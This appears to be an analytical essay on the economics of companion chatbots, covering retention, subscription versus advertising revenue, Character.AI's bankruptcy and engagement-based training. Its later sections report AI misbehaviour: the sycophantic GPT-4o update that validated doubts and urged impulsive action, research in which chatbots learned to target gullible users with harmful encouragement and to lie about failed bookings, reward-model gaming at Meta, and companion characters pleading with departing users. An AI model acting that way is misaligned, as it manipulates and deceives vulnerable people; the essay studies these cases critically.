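Satisfied users may also recommend the chatbot to others. If each user who leaves because her need has gone brings in *q* new subscribers on average, *p* + *q* replaces *p* in the formula. For example, if ten such users bring in three new subscribers between them, the return rate that the resolving chatbot needs falls from 0.77 to 0.47. If *p* + *q* rose above 1.33, every 1,000 subscribers would eventually lead to more than 1,000 others, and the resolving chatbot would keep growing until there were no more lonely people to sign up.

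Complaints would also help the resolving chatbot, because it disappoints only 250 of every 1,000 users, compared with 800 for the soothing one. If every ten dissatisfied users who left deterred three people who would otherwise have subscribed, the threshold for *p* + *q* would fall from 0.77 to 0.70.

There are reasons to expect *q* to be small for emotional support. Kuyda compared the stigma around relationships with chatbots to the early days of online dating, when people were ashamed to say they had met online, and people seldom recommend what embarrasses them. Ruth might also credit the choir rather than the chatbot. The formula also leaves out recommendations from the soothing chatbot's subscribers, who feel better every evening and stay twice as long, so they have more time to tell their friends.

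The remaining argument is that a rival can win users by serving them better. In *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, an October 2025 interview with Kuyda, Rödder put the number of active companion apps at more than 300. A user who suspects that her chatbot isn't helping can try another right away, unless she is too attached to leave.

Competition of this kind rewards whatever users recognise as better, which may or may not meet their needs. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That same month, NE Herald reports, OpenAI released GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o, then brought the older model back because so many users demanded it. Customers can evidently make a chatbot company change course within days, but here they did so to recover a model that OpenAI had just criticised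 over dependency. Some of them may have been right that the model helped them, but the strength of the demand doesn't show how many.

### Why a return visit is ambiguous

The main objection to the companies' case is that a return visit doesn't show whether the chatbot met the user's needs. According to Buteau, Turley said on OpenAI's podcast in 2025 that a user's return after three months "clearly means we did something right". A three-month test filters out people who were only curious, but it still counts users who return and are still lonely.

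Suppose a chatbot helps 50 of the 100 people who use it on Monday and fails the other 50. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second return on Tuesday, 65 people return, of whom the chatbot helped 35. That is 54%, barely higher than the 50% it helped among all users. Now suppose that the need can end, and that only 20% of the people the chatbot helped return, compared with 60% of the rest. Then it helped just 10 of the 40 who return, or 25%, so a return is evidence that the chatbot failed the user. The company can't tell which situation it is in unless it knows what people came for and what happened to them afterwards.

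Research on use and well-being is consistent with this view. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, finds that well-being was more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that active minutes and active days barely mattered. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) reports that people who used AI deliberately and felt in control of it tended to be doing better, and that more than a third of respondents sometimes used it out of habit rather than need. These are correlations among users of one general assistant, and they could look different for companion chatbots. Still, they give little support for treating heavy use as evidence that a chatbot harms its users, as some critics do, or that it helps them, as some companies do.

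Asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't fully settle whether their needs are met. In a separate study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic looked for exchanges that might undermine a person's own judgement, for example when Claude drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged. Only between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations had the potential for severe harm of this kind, but users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably.

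A user can also get what she asked for while a different need goes unmet. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them. Those who stopped for fourteen days became slightly less lonely than the others and saw more people in person, and the difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, so their expectations may account for part of the effect. But many described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. ChatGPT may have been doing those tasks well, giving users good reason to return, while replacing some of the conversations that had kept them from being lonely.

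## The case that it depends on how the company is paid

On the third view, the way a company is paid determines whether longer sessions raise or lower its profit. Critics and chatbot companies disagree about why people keep coming back, but both tend to assume that a company gains from heavier use. Under a flat fee, heavier use can instead lower profit by raising computing costs, as it did for Ruth's company in the March when she talked every night.

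### Adding computing costs to the two chatbots

The earlier comparison of a soothing and a resolving chatbot left out costs. Suppose an hour of conversation costs $0.20 to compute, and people talk to the soothing chatbot for 60 hours a month and to the resolving one for 10. As before, they stay with the soothing chatbot for ten months on average and with the resolving one for five. The company either charges users $10 a month, or charges nothing and sells advertising worth $0.30 per hour of conversation.

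| | Soothing chatbot | Resolving chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of conversation a month | 60 | 10 |
| Computing cost a month | $12 | $2 |
| Monthly profit with a $10 fee | −$2 | $8 |
| Profit per user with a $10 fee | −$20 | $40 |
| Monthly profit with advertising and no fee | $6 | $1 |
| Profit per user with advertising and no fee | $60 | $5 |

With the fee, the soothing chatbot loses money because each user costs $2 a month more than she pays and stays for ten months. With advertising, each hour of use brings in 10 cents more than it costs, and the soothing chatbot earns twelve times as much as the resolving one. The chatbots and their users are the same in both cases.

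More generally, a user who stays for *L* months, pays a monthly fee *f* and talks for *h* hours a month brings in a total profit of *L* × (*f* + (*a* − *k*) × *h*), where *a* is advertising revenue per hour and *k* is computing cost per hour. An extra hour increases profit only if *a* is larger than *k*. Advertising revenue of 15 cents an hour, the rate implied by Ark Invest's estimate for companion apps, would not cover computing costs of 20 cents an hour. With no fee, the company would then lose $30 per user on the soothing chatbot and $2.50 on the resolving one.

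A flat fee protects users less than the table suggests. Computing keeps getting cheaper, and if it costs less than about 9 cents an hour, the soothing chatbot earns more under the flat fee too. (The two earn the same when 10 × (10 − 60*k*) = 5 × (10 − 10*k*), which gives *k* ≈ 0.09.) The company could also cap use at ten hours a month. If nobody left because of the cap, the soothing chatbot would earn $80 per user, twice as much as the resolving one. The two would earn the same only if the cap annoyed users enough to cut their average stay to five months.

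A flat fee discourages companies from prolonging conversations but still rewards them for prolonging subscriptions. They profit most from subscribers who seldom talk to their companion but would hate to lose it.

### Character.AI's finances

Character.AI held people's attention for longer than most products do and still ran out of money. It had 20 million monthly active users in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, and Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, put average use at 80 minutes a day. Few of these people paid. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives about 139,000 subscribers, under 0.7% of monthly users, without a clear source. The number is at least plausible, because that many subscribers paying $9.99 each would bring in about $1.4 million a month, which is within the range the company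 later gave a court.

The fullest figures come from a declaration to the bankruptcy court by Colin Adams, Character.AI's current chief executive. Koebler (2026) reported on the declaration for the news site 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Bot Mutiny repeats his figures in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) but says its writers could not retrieve the declaration.

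By this account, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Subscriptions brought in at most $2.8 million a month and at times less than $1 million. Total monthly revenue, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) instead says monthly revenue exceeded $5.3 million, which may only be looser wording. If $5.3 million was the peak, even the company's best month of revenue was less than its average monthly computing costs in each of the three years.

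The company tried to lower the cost of conversations and earn more from them. It moved to cheaper chips, adapted openly available models instead of developing its own, and cut staff. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. None of the measures Bot Mutiny lists was meant to shorten conversations. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month within 13 months. Even then, advertisers paid only about 36 cents for each dollar the company spent on computing, so an extra hour of free use still lost money on average.

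By August 2026 Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. On October 12 it filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if no workable bid arrived.

Character.ai approached 28 possible buyers and got one offer, which it could not use, according to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology but did not want the app. It also hired most of the people who had built the app, 66 of 86 staff according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026).

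In November a company called Smirks and Pangs opened the bidding for everything else at $10 million, one day after its owners registered it in Delaware. According to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026), "everything else" meant the app, the AI models, users' chats and the accounts through which Character.AI sells advertising. Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of this, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge must still approve the sale, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected to the terms for transferring chat histories. Character.AI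 says that the buyer will keep running the platform and will receive no accounts belonging to users under 18.

### How far the Character.AI case supports the argument

The case shows that a company can fail despite very high engagement, but not that computing costs alone caused the failure. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families had sued Character.AI, claiming that their children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. Koebler reports that the company partly blames its legal costs but calls the business unsustainable even without them. The monthly figures suggest that both causes mattered. Character.AI would still have lost at least $1 million in August 2026 if computing had been free. The low sale price is also weak evidence about the value of engaged users, because the company's banker said that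 the lawsuits and regulators had put bidders off.

A larger difficulty is that nearly all of Character.AI's users paid nothing. The soothing chatbot in the worked example loses money on subscribers who talk too much, but Character.AI lost money mostly on heavy users of its free service. Its subscribers may well have been profitable.

A rough calculation supports this. If a fifth of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users opened the app on any given day in 2025 and talked for 80 minutes, they would have talked for 160 million hours a month, and the $10 million of computing would come to about 6 cents an hour. A subscriber who talked for 60 hours would have cost the company less than $4 of her $10 fee. The one-fifth is a guess. If the true share was a tenth, she would have cost $7.50, or 12.5 cents an hour. The company makes money from her in both cases, before app-store fees. But the soothing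 chatbot in the example earns more than the resolving one at 6 cents an hour and less at 12.5 cents, so we can't tell from the company's accounts which kind of chatbot a flat fee favours.

Investors also funded use of Character.AI that brought in no revenue, putting in $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. PYMNTS calculated in 2025 that a sale at that price would value the company at 33 times its annual revenue, roughly in line with other AI apps. Investors who pay such prices presumably expect a large and devoted audience to become profitable later. While that expectation lasts, as it did for about three years in Character.AI's case, a company can benefit from hours of conversation that lose money, whatever its subscribers pay.

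There are few reliable figures for Character.AI's competitors. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* puts the revenue of Chai, another companion app, at about $40 million a year from over 10 million users, and links this to Chai's smaller and cheaper models. It also describes Replika as having fewer users but earning more from each because it relies more on subscriptions. These are outside estimates of revenue and don't show either company's profit. People do pay for companions. PYMNTS reports that companion apps took in $150 million through mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023.

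### Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

Under a flat fee, the subscriber who costs a company least is one who has stopped using the product but keeps paying. Economists first studied this closely in gyms. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract paid over $70 a month and went about 4.3 times, or more than $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Those who quit cancelled an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence explains most of this, because people expect to exercise more and cancel sooner than they do.

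In *Selling Subscriptions* (2025), Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment card records to show similar inertia among subscribers to ten popular services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, her subscription lapses unless she enters the new details, so she has to decide whether she still wants it. Cancellations jumped when cards were replaced. The researchers estimate that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

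Suppose that subscribers who no longer need a chatbot are as slow to cancel as the gym members, while dissatisfied subscribers cancel promptly because they have a reason to. Each forgetful user then pays $23 for months in which she costs nothing to serve. If Ruth makes a friend and forgets about her subscription until June, the company keeps earning money from her after her loneliness is over. Three quarters of the resolving chatbot's users leave because their need has gone, so its average profit per user rises by about $17, from $40 to $57. Only a fifth of the soothing chatbot's users leave for that reason, so its average profit rises by less than $5.

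This is still a poor deal for Ruth, but her unmet need isn't what makes the company money. Her case also makes retention harder to interpret. Ruth would count as retained if the company tracks who still pays, but as lost if it tracks who still chats. If most subscribers keep paying while use falls, that could mean the chatbot has helped many of them or that it has bored them.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

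According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August 31 they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. At the launch, users who didn't want advertisements could buy a higher plan or accept fewer free messages a day. The second option shows plainly that the advertisements pay for extra messages.

$1 billion a year, spread over the 2.5 billion messages that people send ChatGPT each day, is about a tenth of a cent per message. At that average, someone in Ruth's position who sends sixty messages on each of thirty evenings would earn OpenAI about $2 a month. The true figure for her is probably lower. OpenAI matches advertisements to the content of a conversation, and a user who is comparing running shoes is worth more to most advertisers than one who is describing a bad day, because the first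 has shown an intention to buy.

Competitors use conversations in different ways. Google uses both the question and the generated answer to place advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear in its search results. Microsoft uses signals from the conversation to choose advertisements in its Copilot assistant. Meta uses conversations with its AI features to personalise the advertisements people see across its apps. A conversation can therefore be valuable to Meta for what the user reveals, even if it is short and contains no advertisement. That gives a company a reason to encourage users to confide in its chatbot, which is a different incentive from prolonging a chat. Anthropic remains strictly free of advertising, according to *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

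Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalised features. US Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban advertising to minors in chatbots.

### Models of advertising against subscription

Zhang and colleagues built a mathematical model of a company that decides whether to put an advertisement in each answer it gives a non-subscriber. Answers cost the same to compute with or without an advertisement. An advertisement earns money immediately if the user reads the answer, but she becomes more likely to leave for good as she sees more advertisements. An answer without one earns nothing at the time, but it adds to her good experience of the service, which makes her more likely to stay and eventually subscribe.

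The company's best policy is to show an advertisement only when it pays more than a cutoff, which is the future income the company gives up by showing it. Suppose that a new subscriber is worth $60, and that one answer without an advertisement raises the chance that a user will ever subscribe by 1 in 5,000. That answer is worth 1.2 cents in future income, so the company should accept an advertisement that pays 3 cents and refuse one that pays 1 cent. The cutoff rises when subscriptions are more valuable, and also when there is competition, because an irritated user can go elsewhere. In simulations, heavy advertising brought in more money at first, then shrank the user base and slowed the growth of subscriptions. Switching later to answers without advertisements did not fully repair the damage.

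These results support the companies' view that treating users well is profitable, though much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The model assumes that a good experience always raises retention and that users never run out of questions. In the basic version subscribers never leave, although an extension allows them to. The model explains why a company might avoid spoiling a service that people want, but it doesn't include users who leave because they no longer need the service. Its hopeful result about competition also differs from Ichihashi and Kim's, in which companies competing for users' scarce time make their services more addictive. The company in Zhang and colleagues' model chooses only whether to show an advertisement, so it cannot make its service more addictive.

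Ji and colleagues ask more broadly how a company without competitors should design a whole set of plans, choosing the quality, amount of advertising and price of each. Consumers differ in how much they value quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company can't observe where each consumer falls. Better quality costs more to provide. Advertising makes the service less useful, for instance because users trust the answers less or withhold details. But it earns more on a better service, because a more capable model can infer what the user wants.

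A company that relies on subscriptions alone has a reason to neglect people who would pay little. If it improves the cheap plan, some customers on the expensive plan will switch to it unless the company lowers the expensive plan's price. Ji and colleagues measure this with a "virtual value", which is a consumer's valuation minus the revenue the company loses elsewhere by serving her. For a valuation *θ* it equals *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*))/*f*(*θ*), where *F*(*θ*) is the share of consumers with lower valuations and *f*(*θ*) is the density of consumers at that point. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2*θ* − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half. A company without advertising would offer those people nothing useful, even though they would benefit somewhat from the service and might pay a little for it.

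Advertising can make it worthwhile for a company to serve people who can't afford a subscription. This matters for emotional support, because people who can't afford a therapist may be unable to afford a good chatbot either. But other users lose out. Plans with some advertising become worse than they would be under pure subscription, which makes them less attractive alternatives to the ad-free plan, so the company can charge ad-free subscribers more for the same service. For consumers as a group, a moderate limit on advertising can be better than either a ban or no limit. When computing gets cheaper, the company improves its service and shows fewer ads on some plans, but its total advertising revenue can still rise.

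Quality in this model means whatever consumers value, including a larger allowance of messages. An hour of comfort each night and a suggestion that ends someone's loneliness both count as quality, in proportion to how much the user values them. If users can't tell whether a chatbot has solved their problem or only relieved it, a company can offer more quality in this sense without meeting the need. Like Zhang and colleagues, Ji and colleagues help explain when advertising damages a service, but their model can't show which of the two imaginary chatbots a company would build.

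### Where the three views part

Four disputed questions separate the views, and evidence can bear on each.

1. Do companies select and train their chatbots on engagement? The critics' argument requires it. OpenAI denies optimising for time spent, though it openly values return visits. If payment is what matters, companies that live on advertising should pursue long sessions much harder than those that live on flat fees. A subscription company that lengthened conversations at its own expense would be awkward for the third view, unless investors were rewarding it for growth.

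2. Do people value the features that keep them talking? The companies' case is much stronger if users would still choose those features after thinking about it. If users regret the time, long use is poor evidence of a good product. An advertiser pays the same in either case.

3. Does use resolve the need, or only bring relief? If lonely people who use a chatbot for months become lastingly less lonely, critics will struggle to argue that the metrics reward failure. If they feel better each evening but are no less lonely by the spring, companies can't count return visits as success. The answer may differ between needs that end and needs that recur.

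4. Have similar products profited from leaving needs unmet? Dating apps face the problem in its purest form, since a customer who finds a lasting partner has no further use for the app. Social media and games have had years to find out what longer use is worth to them. If the critics are right, such products should tend to hold people without satisfying them, however they charge. If the third view is right, products that charge in different ways should treat their users differently.

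## Do companies select and train chatbots on engagement?

At least two companies say they do. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, and Meta, whose AI characters chat with people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, have published papers on how they made their chatbots more engaging. OpenAI has acknowledged that users' ratings probably helped make one version of ChatGPT sycophantic. It is much harder to establish what these companies knew about the effect on lonely users.

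### Two routes from a metric to a reply

The first route is the A/B test, which led the team at Ruth's company to keep the reassuring version. A company gives a random group of users a new version of the chatbot, leaves a similar group on the old one, and releases the new version to everyone if it does better on a metric such as retention.

The second route is training. The company logs conversations and labels each reply by what the user did next, for example 1 if she wrote back and 0 if she didn't. It then trains a reward model to predict that label for new replies. The chatbot can draft several replies and send the one with the highest score. The company can instead train the next version on high-scoring replies, or use reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

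Suppose Ruth writes that it has been a long day, and the chatbot drafts two replies. One asks what happened, and the other suggests that she go to choir practice, which starts in half an hour. If 80% of users answer questions like the first and 50% answer suggestions like the second, a system that picks the reply users are more likely to answer will send Ruth the question. A reply that gets no answer is labeled 0, whether the user went to choir or closed the app because the reply bored her.

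Training and selection usually cover different lengths of time. A reward model trained on users' next messages can favour replies that keep Ruth talking tonight, but only a test lasting several weeks would count her cancellation against the version that helped her find a friend.

### Chai's experiments

The clearest published case, though an old one, comes from Chai's app, where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on the app with GPT-J, a small language model further trained on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.

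The researchers trained reward models on data from the app's conversations. One version predicted whether the user would keep chatting, and another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that scored highest.

Chai measured retention by giving each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days. The figures below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

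| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have kept about 13% active. In other tests that used more training data, conversations grew by 50% or more.

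The version that produced the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. The version that avoided replies users rejected barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. This gives the companies' view some support, since people evidently leave a chatbot that disappoints them. But a user may reject a reply because it is dull or out of character, and Chai didn't measure whether anyone became less lonely. Irvine and colleagues wanted to build an entertaining chatbot, and return visits are a better measure of entertainment than of emotional support.

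Computing costs limited how many drafts Chai generated for each reply. Drafting four replies costs about four times as much as drafting one. Sixteen drafts lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but would have cost four times as much as four drafts. Each extra second of waiting also shortened conversations by about 3%. Irvine and colleagues settled on four drafts as a compromise.

GPT-J is tiny by current standards, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the same method would add to a modern chatbot. Chai's aims have changed less than its models. Its paper *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) calls retention the industry standard and engagement the "main objective function". The company's own history, CHAI's *Strategic Round II*, credits the 2023 reward model with a "huge boost" to day-30 retention. In a June 2025 press release carried by WFMJ, Chai said it trained its models on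 users' preferences, partly to lengthen retention. It also said its users spent 196% more time in its mobile app than ChatGPT users spent in ChatGPT's app.

By July 2026 Chai had annual revenue of over $100 million and about 15 staff, according to a press release from CHAI (2026). Apple was then reviewing the app for its store. Chai's chief executive, William Beauchamp, said he believed the latest version was the safest the company had released, but a company can make an app safer and still train it to bring people back.

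### Meta's characters and the "Love" reaction

Meta's account is more recent and covers a much larger company. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters and state that their goal was to improve engagement. They measured breadth, roughly how regularly the average user engaged during a test, and depth, the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at all. They don't say whether they counted that amount in messages, minutes or something else.

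Meta released eight versions of its chatbot after the public launch in July 2024 and tested each for seven days on random groups of users. Seven of them raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the gain came from a feature that lets the chatbot send unrequested pictures.

Nie and colleagues trained their chatbot mainly on the choices of paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. They relied less on users' behaviour. To help choose replies for use as training examples, they used models that predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They decided against using these predictions directly in reinforcement learning, partly because a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups could become sycophantic. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

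Even the annotators' preferences were an imperfect guide to engagement. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well with the reward model without becoming more engaging to people. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

Some of the changes over the 15 versions were probably good for users. The chatbot followed its character's instructions more reliably, lectured people less and refused fewer harmless requests. Its replies also became more positive in tone, which could mean better company or more flattery. Nie and colleagues describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they report results on engagement, safety and reply quality, not on whether users had more company in their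 lives. A seven-day test would also be too short to catch most people who stop chatting because they have made a friend.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how another Meta team trained a model directly on "Love" reactions, hearts that users of the Meta AI assistant can attach to replies. The team chose this reaction partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight given to hearts.

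With the heaviest weighting, the share of replies that received a heart rose by 28%, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1.28 in 1,000. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the chatbot also began saying goodbye for no reason, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so training on hearts had taught the model to say goodbye more often. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

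Training on Meta's hearts, which favoured warm endings, produced a chatbot that hurried users out of conversations, although critics usually worry that training on users' behaviour will produce one that keeps them talking. Chai's labels did favour replies that kept people talking, so the choice of signal evidently matters a great deal. Neither signal shows whether a user's trouble is over or the user merely feels better.

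### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI used both routes in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

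Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Despite the testers' unease, the company launched the model because the users seemed to like it.

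OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It initially believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably added to the problem. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

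OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch even when A/B tests look good. In some cases it would also let volunteers try a model before launch. It didn't promise in the post to stop training on users' ratings, which it still considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

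A thumbs-up measures approval rather than time spent, so this part of the case is weak evidence that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations. It is better evidence that users can approve of a chatbot that serves them badly, and that a company may trust their ratings over its own experts.

Users' preferences may have shaped GPT-4o well before that update. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. People involved told the Journal that the method was known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little in science or reasoning, although people liked the model.

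### Reports of OpenAI's internal targets

In November 2025 the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes messages that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These messages came a month before the April update, so that update can't have been the only cause of such reactions.

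The Times gives a more critical account of the launch than OpenAI does. According to the Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. OpenAI reportedly overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's summary adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

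OpenAI confirms that it gave users' response more weight than its testers' doubts, and that its A/B tests look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But it is the Times that reports that return visits in particular decided the release. If the report is right, OpenAI was following its stated policy of valuing return visits when it released a model it soon regretted.

The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway, but they do show what was at stake in deciding how much to trust return rates. The Star's reprint, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reports that OpenAI had made the chatbot safer by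 the time the investigation appeared, and raises the question of whether the changes would hold back its growth.

The pressure to keep users continued. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, calling it "a critical time for ChatGPT" and delaying other projects, including advertising, to improve the product. The Journal links the user signals that shaped GPT-4o to signals Altman mentioned in that memo. This suggests that OpenAI still saw these signals as a way to improve ChatGPT seven months after the withdrawal, but it does not suggest that OpenAI repeated the mistake.

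### When only a few users reward bad advice

An average rating can hide how a chatbot treats a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training could produce this outcome. They had a small Meta model, which already had safety training, talk to simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more of what was rated well and less of what was rated badly.

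In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users reward encouragement, and gave those users traits such as gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged them, while it continued to give the other 98% suitable advice. It still treated the two groups differently when the details no longer described anyone as gullible.

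Such behaviour is easy to miss. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none of it (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect it either, because the scores were no different from the original model's. This matters for emotional support because the people who rely on chatbots most are a small minority.

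The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little for the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but not always. A flight-booking chatbot had learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. With the filter, it stopped lying but tried to talk users out of the trip.

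These results show that a chatbot can learn to target susceptible users, but they don't measure how often commercial chatbots do so. No real people took part, and the researchers designed the simulated users to rate harmful replies highly. They argue that a few real users probably give such ratings, and that a few would be enough for a chatbot to learn this behaviour. OpenAI's sycophantic update makes their argument more plausible, although OpenAI described a general change in behaviour, not one aimed at susceptible users.

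The experiment also doesn't show a chatbot learning to keep a person lonely for months, which is what critics of companion apps fear most. The chatbot learned from ratings within one or two exchanges, so it learned to please someone immediately. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. An A/B test on long-term retention could still select for a chatbot that keeps people lonely, even if the chatbot never learned to do so as a strategy.

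### Rewards, notifications and messages that come first

Companies can also raise engagement through the design of the app around the chatbot. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, audited five popular companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) in November 2025. One researcher followed a script in each app, from signing up to buying and cancelling a subscription. Other team members annotated the recordings for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users' choices or information in ways that benefit the company and disadvantage the user.

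They recorded 276 across the five apps. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for opening the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications. Linky put the daily reward on its subscription page, so users saw the prices when they collected it. Paradot told users that a character was forming memories of them, then showed them an offer to upgrade when they tried to read those memories. HiWaifu played a full-screen advertisement whenever users opened a chat.

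Several apps contacted users first. Linky sent many unsolicited messages, and its notifications didn't make clear whether they came from AI characters or other people. Apps that didn't reward daily visits prompted users to return in other ways, such as by sending notifications or having a character say it was worried about their absence.

The researchers also told the characters that they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Most of the characters expressed sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". The researchers sent each app only one such message, so this doesn't show how often the characters respond that way. It is also unclear whether anyone wrote the pleading into the product or the model picked it up from dialogue in fiction.

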